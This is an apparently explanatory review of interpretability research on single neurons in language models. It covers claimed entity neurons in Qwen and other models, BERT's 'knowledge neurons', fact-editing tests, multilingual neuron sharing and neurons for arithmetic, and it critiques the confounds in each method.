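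In Qwen3-8B, the top neuron for London is in layer 0, where the MLP receives little more than the current token and one round of attention. Suppressing this neuron strongly reduces recall of facts about London, so a neuron can evidently have a large effect on factual recall at a depth where simple word detectors are common. Its position in layer 0 doesn't prove that it is a word detector, because a first-layer neuron can also use nearby words. *Localising recognition* traces a first-layer neuron whose input depends on an attention head that helps separate known names from unknown ones.

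A question that identifies the entity without naming it would test whether the neuron does more than process the name. If suppressing the Obama neuron also made the model worse at answering "Who is married to the 44th president of the United States?", the neuron would be involved in more than processing his name. If the model still answered such questions as well as before, that would suggest that the neuron handles the name and other parts of the model retrieve facts about him.

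### Aliases, acronyms, misspellings and translations

Yona and colleagues did test the input half by changing the form of the name. They reran the selection procedure with each new form and checked whether the same neuron came first. The test is demanding because a randomly chosen neuron would match only about once in 530,000 tries. It can also be too strict, because a neuron that dropped to second place would count as a failure even if it still responded strongly.

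The reported tests on Qwen2.5-7B cover three entities. Most variants in the spelling or phrasing of "Barack Obama" lead to the same neuron in layer 2. The acronym "FBI" and the agency's full name share another neuron in layer 2, and the name "Paris" in several scripts leads to a single neuron in layer 1.

The three results differ in how strongly they count against a token detector. "President Obama" ends in the same token as "Barack Obama", so a detector for " Obama" would respond to both. A misspelled surname is a better test because it usually changes the tokens. The FBI result is stronger still, because "Federal Bureau of Investigation" ends in a different word and doesn't contain the acronym. A detector for one token would not respond to both names, although a neuron might do so by detecting two separate strings, much as Pythia's phrase neurons respond to many unrelated phrases.

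The Paris result also rules out a detector for one English token, and it is impressive so early in the network. However, a city's name in another script is often a transliteration, so a neuron that detected only the name "Paris" in every script would produce the same result. Yona and colleagues report no test with descriptions such as "the French capital".

The best substitute for the photograph in the brain experiments would be an alias that shares no words with the famous name. The list of 200 entities includes Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali, whose birth names, Samuel Clemens and Cassius Clay, are well known and meet this condition. The detailed tests cover only two of the 200 entities, plus the FBI, which isn't on the list. Three entities are enough to show that some cells in Qwen2.5-7B depend on more than one string, but far too few to estimate how many of the 131 trustworthy cells do.

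Results were weaker in the four models outside the Qwen family. The last column below gives the share of changed names that led to exactly the same top neuron:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression filter | Of these, passed injection | Same top cell after a change of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

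For comparison, 75 of the 131 cells in Qwen2.5-7B passed the injection test by a similar criterion. Each type of name change had only ten attempts, so differences between rates of 30 and 50 per cent mean little. The rates also combine respellings, acronyms and translations. They would be evidence for word detectors if most of the matches came from variants that kept the surname, but evidence for concept neurons, even at 30 per cent, if most came from acronyms and other scripts.

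Llama-3.1-8B has the highest rate for changes of form and is tied for the lowest success rate for injection, while OLMo-7B has the opposite pattern. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with treating what activates a neuron and what its output can do as separate questions.

### Entities that share a last word

Yona and colleagues published a table of all 200 top cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which allows another check. They don't discuss which entities share a cell, so the comparison here is an independent reading of their table.

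Only three pairs of entities share a top cell, and in each pair the two names end in the same word. To see whether a shared word or a related meaning is responsible, we can compare them with other related pairs in the table:

| Entities | Same last word? | Top cells (layer, neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| Troy; Helen of Troy | yes | both 2, 17460 |
| Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | yes | both 2, 10473 |
| Japan; Empire of Japan | yes | both 1, 7726 |
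| Mexico; New Mexico | yes | 1, 977; 4, 10866 |
| Jesus; Jesus in Islam | no | 1, 8526; 1, 5588 |
| Rome; Roman Republic | no | 4, 5848; 1, 6083 |
| China; Republic of China 1912–1949 | no | 2, 6806; 0, 6408 |
| New York; New York City | no | 1, 11260; 1, 1139 |

Japan and the Empire of Japan are weak evidence for a word detector, because the empire was an earlier form of the same country and an entity neuron could reasonably respond to both. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid are harder to explain this way, since one is a city and the other a football club. The same applies to Troy and Helen of Troy, a city and a woman in Greek legend.

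Three of the four pairs of entities with the same last word share a cell, while none of the four related pairs with different last words does. This suggests that the cells respond to the last token, though eight pairs are not many and the second group is a selection of obvious cases. Close association between the entities could also explain the shared cells, since human concept cells respond to associated things too. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a neuron that responded both to an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!*. But if association were enough, we might expect Rome and the Roman Republic, or the two entries for Jesus, to share a cell as well.

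Mexico and New Mexico are the exception. The table lists different neurons for them, so the procedure doesn't always return a detector for the last token. But an n-gram detector for "New Mexico" would be enough to explain the difference, without an entity neuron. The Mexico neuron may also respond strongly to "New Mexico" and rank second, since the table lists only the highest-scoring neuron for each name.

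The shared neurons also show how much the suppression result depends on which control is used. The same neuron passes the filter for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, so suppressing it reduces recall about both the city and the club. Against a control such as London, either effect would look specific to one entity. Helen of Troy's neuron failed the filter, although the same neuron passed for Troy. We'd expect this if the neuron represents the word "Troy", which matters more to facts about the city than to facts about Helen. A stricter filter would use controls that share a word with the target, such as Paris Hilton for Paris.

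### Titles and ambiguous names

Many of the film and television titles in the table are ordinary words. The cells for *Cars*, *Friends*, *Lost*, *Rent*, *Seven*, *Suits* and *Up* passed the suppression filter. Yona and colleagues do not report testing whether these cells also respond to the words in their ordinary sense.

The templates make the problem worse for these titles. The list of attributes includes "purpose" and "cost", so a prompt may read "The purpose of Cars" or "The cost of Rent", with only a capital letter to mark the word as a title. The model could easily process these phrases as being about vehicles or housing. A neuron with a stable response to such prompts may be unrelated to the film or the musical.

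Suppressing or injecting the neuron on the question "Who directed Cars?" can't show whether it represents the film or only the word "cars". The word "directed" already indicates a film, so later layers could identify the title even if the neuron supplied only the word. A simple test would compare the neuron's activation at " Cars" in "Pixar released the film Cars" and "a dealer in Used Cars". The token is spelled and capitalized the same way in both, so a difference couldn't come from its spelling, although it could still come from a nearby word such as "film". Another test would suppress the neuron and ask how many wheels a car has. If the model did worse on this question too, the neuron would be involved in processing the ordinary word as well as the title.

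Research on whole hidden states suggests that many of these early neurons could not distinguish entities that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied how well the hidden states at a name's last token separate entities that share that name. They used GPT-2, Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. These models read left to right, so the researchers gave them each sentence twice and read the state at the name's second occurrence, which let the models use clues that come after the name.

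In Llama-2-7B, the hidden states for the country of Georgia and the state of Georgia were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. The model's score for separating entities across all ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those layers, where 1 is perfect. In the models tested, separation was best about a fifth of the way through the network, or around layer 5 or 6 in a 28-layer model.

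The top neuron for Georgia in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 1. If the two models develop in a similar way, this neuron receives a representation in which the two Georgias are still largely mixed, so it probably responds to both. It would then be a neuron for the name "Georgia", and the model would distinguish the country from the U.S. state later. The same concern applies to Jordan, Phoenix, Florence and Prince, whose neurons are all in layer 1 or 2. It matters less for Barack Obama, whose name rarely refers to anyone else.

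### Matching names across aliases and scripts

A neuron that responds to every name for a person is more plausible if the model as a whole can match those names. Sakata and colleagues also tested whether it can. They measured the difference between two names for an entity by counting the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer name. "Obama" and "Barack Obama" differ by seven characters out of twelve, which gives 0.58.

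The five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 at grouping different names for the same entity. These scores were lower than for ambiguous names but well above those of baselines that used only the words themselves. Performance fell when the difference between the names exceeded 0.8, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5 on such names.

Even these scores may overstate how well the models recognise aliases, because sentences about the same basketball team tend to be similar whichever name they use. Sakata and colleagues also reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions by looking for the directions that best separate labelled entities. Their results show that combinations of many neurons contain the information, but not whether any single neuron matches the names.

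Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names belong to the same person. Each of the 601 pairs combines a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. They studied the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in most detail. The results are especially relevant because that model has nearly the same entity cells as the base version.

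When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen recognised 35.1 per cent of matching pairs with both names in Latin letters and only 8.5 per cent with both in Devanagari. With questions in English, the figures were 56.3 and 28.2 per cent. On a smaller set of 374 pairs in Malayalam script, it recognised 5.3 per cent. It almost never accepted names of two different people as a match, so most of its errors were matching pairs that it rejected.

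The model's internal scores contain much more information than its answers. In the Malayalam test, a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one 92.5 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to the score for "yes" raised Qwen's average accuracy over the two kinds of Marathi pair from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. So the poor answers don't show that the model has no representation of these people.

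The ranking doesn't have to come from knowledge of the people either, because different names for the same person often resemble each other. A simple program comparing only spelling features scored 93.3 per cent on the Marathi pairs, as high as the best classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states. When Gopal and colleagues chose non-matching names with more similar spelling, the program's score fell to 79.6 per cent, while a classifier on the hidden states reached 90.8. So the hidden states contain something beyond those spelling features, although it could still be familiarity with particular strings.

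Familiar spelling mattered a great deal. Automatically converting the Devanagari names into Latin letters cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. These automatic spellings matched the customary Latin spelling for fewer than 5 per cent of names. Using the customary spelling restored the performance seen with Latin names.

This makes it risky to generalise from the Paris cell, since the name Paris appears often in many languages. A neuron could respond to all the common spellings of Paris because each was frequent in training, and the model might have no comparable neuron for a Marathi actor with a stage name. The 601 pairs would make a good test set for entity cells. Running the stability score separately on a person's two names, in each script, would show how often both lead to the same neuron. Pairs with little spelling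 in common would be the most informative.

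## Neurons said to store facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*, help BERT express one particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. This claim is narrower than the one about entity cells, but such a neuron can be mislabeled in more ways because a fact involves two names. The neuron may instead respond to "Ireland", promote "Dublin", or influence almost every prediction the model makes.

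### How to find a fact's neurons

Dai and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). BERT is trained to fill in blanks, so they gave it "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked at the probability of "Dublin". They examined the neurons at the blank. The current token there is always the same mask symbol, which rules out the simplest kind of token detector, but attention can still bring the name "Ireland" to that position.

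They then gave each neuron an attribution score, using a technique called *integrated gradients*:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to $a$. The integral adds up the effect on the answer as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. (In practice, they approximated it with 20 steps.) For a single neuron the result is simply

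$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

so if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. They repeated this with paraphrases of the prompt and kept only the neurons that passed for more than 70 per cent of them. The paraphrases came from ParaRel, which has an average of 8.63 templates for each of the 34 relations they used, and 27,738 facts in all. They adjusted the 70 per cent cut-off for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13, but the method was set up to produce a small number, so this isn't evidence that BERT stores facts in a few neurons.

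### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43. For comparison, Dai and colleagues selected neurons the same way but scored them by their activation. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the probability by 1.47 per cent, and doubling their activations reduced it by 1.27 per cent.

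The first result follows partly from the method. A neuron gets a high score because zeroing it makes the correct answer less likely, and the suppression test then zeroes the same neuron and checks for the same effect. The paper describes no separate set of prompts for the test. The result confirms that the neurons affect the answer, but a neuron that only promoted the word "Dublin" would also pass.

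Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on text from the web. The average was 0.485 at the missing answer in texts that named both the subject and the answer, 0.019 in texts chosen only for naming the subject, with a random word missing, and −0.018 in unrelated prompts. This is good evidence against a detector for the subject's name, which should have responded to the second group too. It doesn't rule out the answer-token confound, because the missing word was "Dublin" in the first group and something else in the second. A fairer control would hide "Dublin" in sentences about other facts, such as where James Joyce was born.

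The paper's examples have the same problem. With "Dublin" hidden, the Ireland neurons averaged 6.36 on a sentence describing it as Ireland's capital and largest city, but −0.30 on one about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland. Both sentences contain "Dublin" and "Ireland", so Dai and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the neurons follow the relation. But BERT would be unlikely to guess "Dublin" in "you can enjoy ___ experience", so a neuron that is active only when the model is about to produce "Dublin" would show the same difference.

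In the same paper, the researchers changed facts by editing the output vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each vector and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. However, this edit makes any neuron that is active at the blank promote the new word, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons are a weak control because many are barely active there.

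### What a paraphrase leaves unchanged

The paraphrase filter was meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. It should remove detectors for the words that express the relation. ParaRel's templates include "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]", and a detector for "member" would respond to only the first. But every prompt for a fact contains the same subject name and has the same missing answer, so the filter can't remove neurons that depend on either. It also can't remove a neuron that affects predictions in almost any sentence.

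Different prompts would separate these possibilities. The table gives the responses we would expect at the blank:

| Prompt | Detector for "Ireland" | Promoter of "Dublin" | General-purpose neuron | Neuron for the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ireland is ___ | active | active | active | active |
| Ireland is on the continent of ___ | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| James Joyce was born in ___ | inactive | active | active | inactive |
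| The capital of Japan is ___ | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| The first prompt in Chinese | inactive | inactive | active | active |

The third column is also a problem in arithmetic, where the answer to a sum is itself a token. Another possibility is a neuron for the relation, which would be active for the capitals of both Ireland and Japan. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such neurons in Llama-2, for relations like the one between a company and its chief executive.

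Dai and colleagues found that two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, so the general-purpose explanation can apply to few of BERT's knowledge neurons. This result is little help in testing the other explanations, since two such facts rarely have the same subject or answer. Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons. Some of these may be relation neurons, and others may promote an answer the facts share, such as "Asia" for Kuwait and Japan. If Kuwait shared more neurons with Japan than with Kenya, the shared answer would be the more likely reason for the overlap.

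Later work suggests that most of the neurons selected for one prompt aren't selected for any rewording of it. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated what share of the neurons selected for at least one paraphrase of a fact were selected for more than one. If three paraphrases gave the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7}, only neuron 1 would recur, so the score would be 1/7. Using Dai's method and a fixed cut-off, they classed 44 per cent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 84 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Even among the other facts, the average score was only 0.16 to 0.21.

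They conclude that, for the inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. A neuron that detects the subject's name or promotes the answer should usually recur across paraphrases, because neither word changes. So most of these neurons probably depend on the wording of the relation, or the method picks many of them by accident. Dai and colleagues' filter keeps the minority that do recur, but those could still be neurons that detect the subject's name or promote the answer.

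### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested whether the method finds anything specific to facts. They applied it to grammatical choices, such as "those" rather than "that" in "Carl cures those horses", using the correct determiner in place of a fact's answer and the noun in place of its subject.

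In BERT, the method found two neurons for this choice. It identified one, in layer 9, for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified the other, in layer 10, for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Suppressing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to select it, so the neuron promotes a class of words rather than a single token.

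However, the class doesn't quite match the grammatical category. Suppressing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe something singular ("scattered rioting") but usually comes before a plural noun. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. This is a fair reading, although the model may use one neuron for both the grammatical rule and the tendency of words to occur together.

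The grammar neurons and the fact neurons are also both small groups found mainly in BERT's top layers. When Niu and colleagues left the paraphrase cut-off at 70 per cent, the average number of neurons ranged from about 2 to 10 for their determiner tests and from 0.2 to 29 for ParaRel's relations. The fact neurons could still have something to do with facts, because one method could locate both kinds of information. But choosing between "that" and "those" also involves a small group of top-layer neurons with a measurable effect on the answer, so finding such a group isn't enough to identify stored knowledge.

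The effects were also often too small to change the model's choice. Suppressing the determiner neurons reduced BERT's accuracy on the sentences above from 100 to 94.8 per cent, the largest drop in the four tests reported. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and data.

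### Do edits carry over to synonyms and reversed facts?

Niu and colleagues also ran a synonym test and a reversal test, but on ROME, which edits an MLP layer's weights without selecting individual neurons. The results are therefore evidence about whether MLPs store facts, and only indirect evidence about Dai and colleagues' neurons.

The synonym test involved changing a person's field of work in the model and then asking for the person's occupation. After an edit that moved the philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should give "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" when it continues "Anaxagoras is a". The test had 568 such cases from 50 fields, including some where the field and the occupation look nothing alike, such as "aviation" and "pilot". The reversal test involved, for example, changing the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome and checking whether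 the model then preferred "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". It had 703 cases of this kind and 234 in the opposite direction.

The edits succeeded on the original prompt 96.37 to 99.82 per cent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 100 per cent of the time in Llama-2-7B. Success rates were much lower in both models on the synonym and reversal tests. In one example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

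The synonym failures are more informative than the reversal failures, because they suggest that an edit ties one answer word to one way of naming the subject. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model may still answer "Italy" when asked which country Rome is the capital of. That isn't obviously a mistake, since the edit doesn't imply that Rome has stopped being Italy's capital. Both kinds of failure may come from how ROME writes the new association rather than from how the model stored the old one.

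Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights may well store complex patterns, interpretable in terms of both grammar and meaning, but that "these patterns do not constitute 'knowledge'". They call them "token expression patterns" and argue that knowing a fact requires more than these patterns provide, including consistency across synonyms. This differs from saying that the neurons are token detectors, and their own plural neuron, which affects a whole range of words, would be a counterexample to that claim.

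### Neurons shared between languages

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase when the two languages use different scripts, because it changes both the subject's name and the answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the group behind *Knowledge Localization*, tried this with English and Chinese. The researchers used multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and scored neurons with a modified form of integrated gradients. For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored above a chosen fraction of the highest score, using a separate fraction for each language. They called the neurons kept in both languages the fact's "language-independent knowledge neurons". Most were in the last one or two layers.

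A neuron that promotes only the English word "Dublin" should not be in both sets, but a general-purpose neuron easily could be, since it affects the answer in either language. The paper does not report how many neurons an English fact shares with a *different* fact in Chinese, which we would need to know to rule out that the shared neurons are general-purpose.

Its editing experiment provides some indirect evidence. The researchers suppressed or enhanced groups of neurons and, for each kind of edit, divided the change in the probability of the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact. The score is the sum of the two ratios, so edits that affected both facts equally would score 2.

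| Neurons edited | English facts, BERT | English facts, GPT | Chinese facts, BERT | Chinese facts, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| The other language's | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

For Chinese facts, the shared neurons are much more specific than either alternative. For English facts, their specificity barely exceeds 2, which is what we'd expect from general-purpose neurons, and editing each language's neurons in turn works better. Chen and colleagues emphasise the Chinese results when they argue that shared neurons are important, but the English results support that argument much less.

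*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) makes the missing comparison by measuring how many neurons two languages share for the same fact and subtracting the overlap expected for different facts. A tokeniser that allocates vocabulary more fairly between the languages generally increased this corrected overlap for German, French and Arabic. General-purpose neurons alone wouldn't explain the increase, because the subtraction should remove them. The effect was much weaker for Chinese, the language in the 2023 study.

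Other studies have mixed results. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared the 50 most active neurons for each fact and found that some facts share neurons across languages while others have separate ones. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. If the sharing came from similarly spelled names, German should have shared more with French. Sharing that doesn't depend on language similarity could come from neurons for meanings or from general-purpose neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) combines the two filters by scoring neurons across several queries and several languages, but a general-purpose neuron could still pass both.

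### General-purpose neurons in GPT-2

The best evidence for the general-purpose explanation comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from zero). Balogh calls 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons a routing circuit. Seven of them are active on 79 to 91 per cent of tokens. Another five are usually active together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and".

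Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to this layer, using 20 factual prompts whose answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for a prompt belonged to the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. He points out that chance is an easy baseline to beat, because the method selects influential neurons and the group is influential by definition. It is more convincing that eight of the group's neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which a neuron for a single fact would not do.

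Four of those eight neurons (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) are also on Niu and colleagues' lists of grammar neurons for GPT-2's layer 11. This independent check does not appear in either paper. Three of the four are among the five neurons listed for choosing masculine pronouns such as "himself", and the fourth is listed for singular verbs. The same neurons thus came up for capital cities, chemical symbols and grammar. Niu and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across many different sentences, so the overlap also shows that a general-purpose neuron can pass this filter.

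Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found in BERT. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. He attributes this to the neurons pushing the output towards common words, so that removing them reveals an answer that attention has already supplied. He also copied the top 20 activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. The model did not switch to the first country's capital in any of five attempts, whereas injecting a single entity cell often worked in Qwen2.5-7B.

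The rise of 8.0 points is unexpected given the attribution formula. A positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone would make the correct answer less likely, so zeroing 20 neurons with high positive scores should normally do the same. The rise is still possible, because the effect of zeroing neurons together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. But a simpler explanation is that the neurons were ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, which would include neurons that make the correct answer less likely. The preprint doesn't specify whether the ranking took sign into account. If it didn't, the experiment did not zero the kind of neuron that Dai and colleagues selected.

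Balogh also describes no paraphrase filter. He looked at the top 20 neurons in one layer, while Dai and colleagues searched all of BERT's layers and ended up with about four neurons per fact. On average, more than 12 of Balogh's top 20 were outside the routing group, and some of those could still be specific to a fact. He also used only 20 prompts, while ParaRel has 253,448.

The two models may also differ in how much they rely on such neurons for this task. GPT-2 has to predict what follows "The capital of France is", where "the" or "a" would be an ordinary continuation. BERT's input includes the full stop after the blank, which makes those words much less likely. Neurons that promote common words would therefore have more influence on GPT-2's answer. It is risky to apply the GPT-2 result to BERT because of this possible difference and because BERT facts with different relations have an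 overlap of only 0.09 neurons. Balogh leaves open whether the result applies. For BERT, the more serious alternative is that a knowledge neuron promotes the answer word, since most of these neurons are near the output and the method selects them for raising that word's probability.

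## Neurons for arithmetic operations

A fact's subject and answer always appear together, so it is hard to tell what a neuron responds to. Arithmetic makes this easier because very different questions can have the same answer. Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 equal 52, so a neuron for addition should respond to the first but not the second, while a neuron that promotes the token "52" should respond to both. The main studies of single neurons did not make this comparison directly, but they provide detailed evidence about what such neurons respond to.

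### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, claim that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit. They claim that the models neither follow a general method such as column addition nor remember every answer. The pattern may be a range (the result is between 150 and 180), a remainder (the first number is even) or an arrangement of digits (the result has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units). For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 150 and 180, and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 8. Together, many such neurons make 158 the most likely answer.

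The study covers Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. The prompts have four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the researchers read the neurons at the equals sign. To rank a neuron, they took a prompt with answer $r$, replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt with answer $r'$, and measured how the probabilities of both answers changed:

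$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

$P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the probability after it. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and that of the other prompt's answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The ratios are 1.2 and 3, so the score is 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from a tiny increase in the probability of an answer that the model still wouldn't give. Neurons that promote particular numbers score high on this measure, but neurons that act earlier in the calculation can too.

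In Llama-3-8B, researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) active in the middle and late layers and fixed the others at their averages. This was enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on sums. They then compared the top neurons with a long list of rules. For a rule that covers $k$ sums, they took the $k$ sums that activate the neuron most and checked how many fit the rule. They counted the neuron as matching the rule if at least 60 per cent did, and 91 per cent of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

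That cut-off is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. A neuron that ignored the first number would still match "the first number is even" on about half of its top sums, so a slight preference could take it past 60 per cent. The ablation results are better evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the rule, and by less on other sums.

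To match neurons to rules about the result, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation on a problem by how strongly its output vector promotes the correct answer. A label about results therefore doesn't always mean that the neuron responds selectively to those results. A neuron that was equally active on every problem would match "result between 150 and 180" if its output happened to promote those number tokens. Some neurons are selective, such as neuron 12439 in layer 24, which is most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180.

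### A grid of sums

Plotting a neuron's activation for many pairs of numbers can show which kind of neuron it is. The invented example below gives the results of sixteen additions and marks where three neurons would be active. Neuron R is active when the result is between 200 and 290, neuron A when the model is about to write "220", and neuron F when the first number is the token "150".

| First number | + 20 | + 70 | + 120 | + 170 |
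|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 120 | 170 | 220 (R, A) |
| 100 | 120 | 170 | 220 (R, A) | 270 (R) |
| 150 | 170 (F) | 220 (R, A, F) | 270 (R, F) | 320 (F) |
| 200 | 220 (R, A) | 270 (R) | 320 | 370 |

Neuron R's activations form a diagonal band, neuron A's form a single diagonal line, and neuron F's form a row. Neuron F responds to a number that attention has moved to the equals sign, so it is not a strict token detector.

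A narrow contrast set would hide these differences. If the positives are 150 + 70 and 150 + 120, and the negatives are 50 + 20 and 50 + 70, then R and F both separate the positives from the negatives perfectly. If every positive has the answer 220, R and A both do so. Adding 150 + 20 to the negatives would rule out F, and adding 100 + 170 to the positives would rule out A.

None of the three is a neuron for addition. Such a neuron would be active in all sixteen cells and inactive on a matching grid of subtractions. R might respond just as well to 300 − 50. Nikankin and colleagues do not claim to have found a neuron for addition, and a neuron like R is consistent with their account.

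### Ranges or digits?

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that some of these rules reflect single digits. They looked for neurons whose activation distinguishes between sums in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 3 in the units, regardless of the other digits. They found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds.

To test the groups, they copied activations from one sum to another. If the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578 and the units group receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3-8B, only the intended digit changed in 51 per cent of additions for the units group, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. This is surprising because the model writes 578 as a single token, so the output format doesn't require it to treat the digits separately.

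The groups are much larger than the sets Nikankin and colleagues found. On average, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer studied belonged to one of the three groups, so membership is weak evidence that an individual neuron is important. The sums used to find the groups also involved no carrying. When the researchers copied the units group's activations from 347 + 415, which involves a carry, into 347 + 231, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units group therefore seems to set the answer's last digit without passing on the carry, as we would expect from neurons that promote that digit.

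In a small exploratory analysis, Baeumel and colleagues found that neurons' rules tended to match their digit group. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that a neuron labelled "result between 200 and 290" may likewise respond to the hundreds digit. The 60 per cent cut-off could easily produce that label, since about nine in ten additions with results in the 200s give 290 or less (for numbers up to 300).

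Checking whether the neuron is active on 295 would be easy. But if it is active on every result from 200 to 299, sums with answers below 1,000 can't show whether it responds to the size of the result or to its hundreds digit. A result of 1,250 could, because its hundreds digit is also 2 but it is far outside the range. However, Llama-3 needs more than one token to write 1,250.

The neurons that researchers find also depend on how the model writes its answer. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens digit that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and none for the units digit. This suggests that most of these neurons help prepare the next token, because neurons that represented the whole sum should also cover the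 units.

### The same sum as symbols, a story and code

The prompts in these studies are all bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied something close to a paraphrase test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by presenting the same calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. They tested three base models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, on all four basic operations. For each operation and format, they chose 200 prompts that the model answered correctly, with as many different answers as possible. They used half of the prompts to find neurons and half to test them.

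They first trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy at the final token first exceeded 50 per cent in layer 19 for all three formats. They therefore studied neurons at the final token in layer 16 and above, a range that includes the layers just before the answer becomes readable. This is a sensible place to look for neurons that produce answers, but a neuron that detects addition problems could act earlier.

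Computing $E$ exactly for every neuron would take a separate run of the model for each one, so they ranked the neurons in two stages. The first stage estimates each neuron's effect from a gradient:

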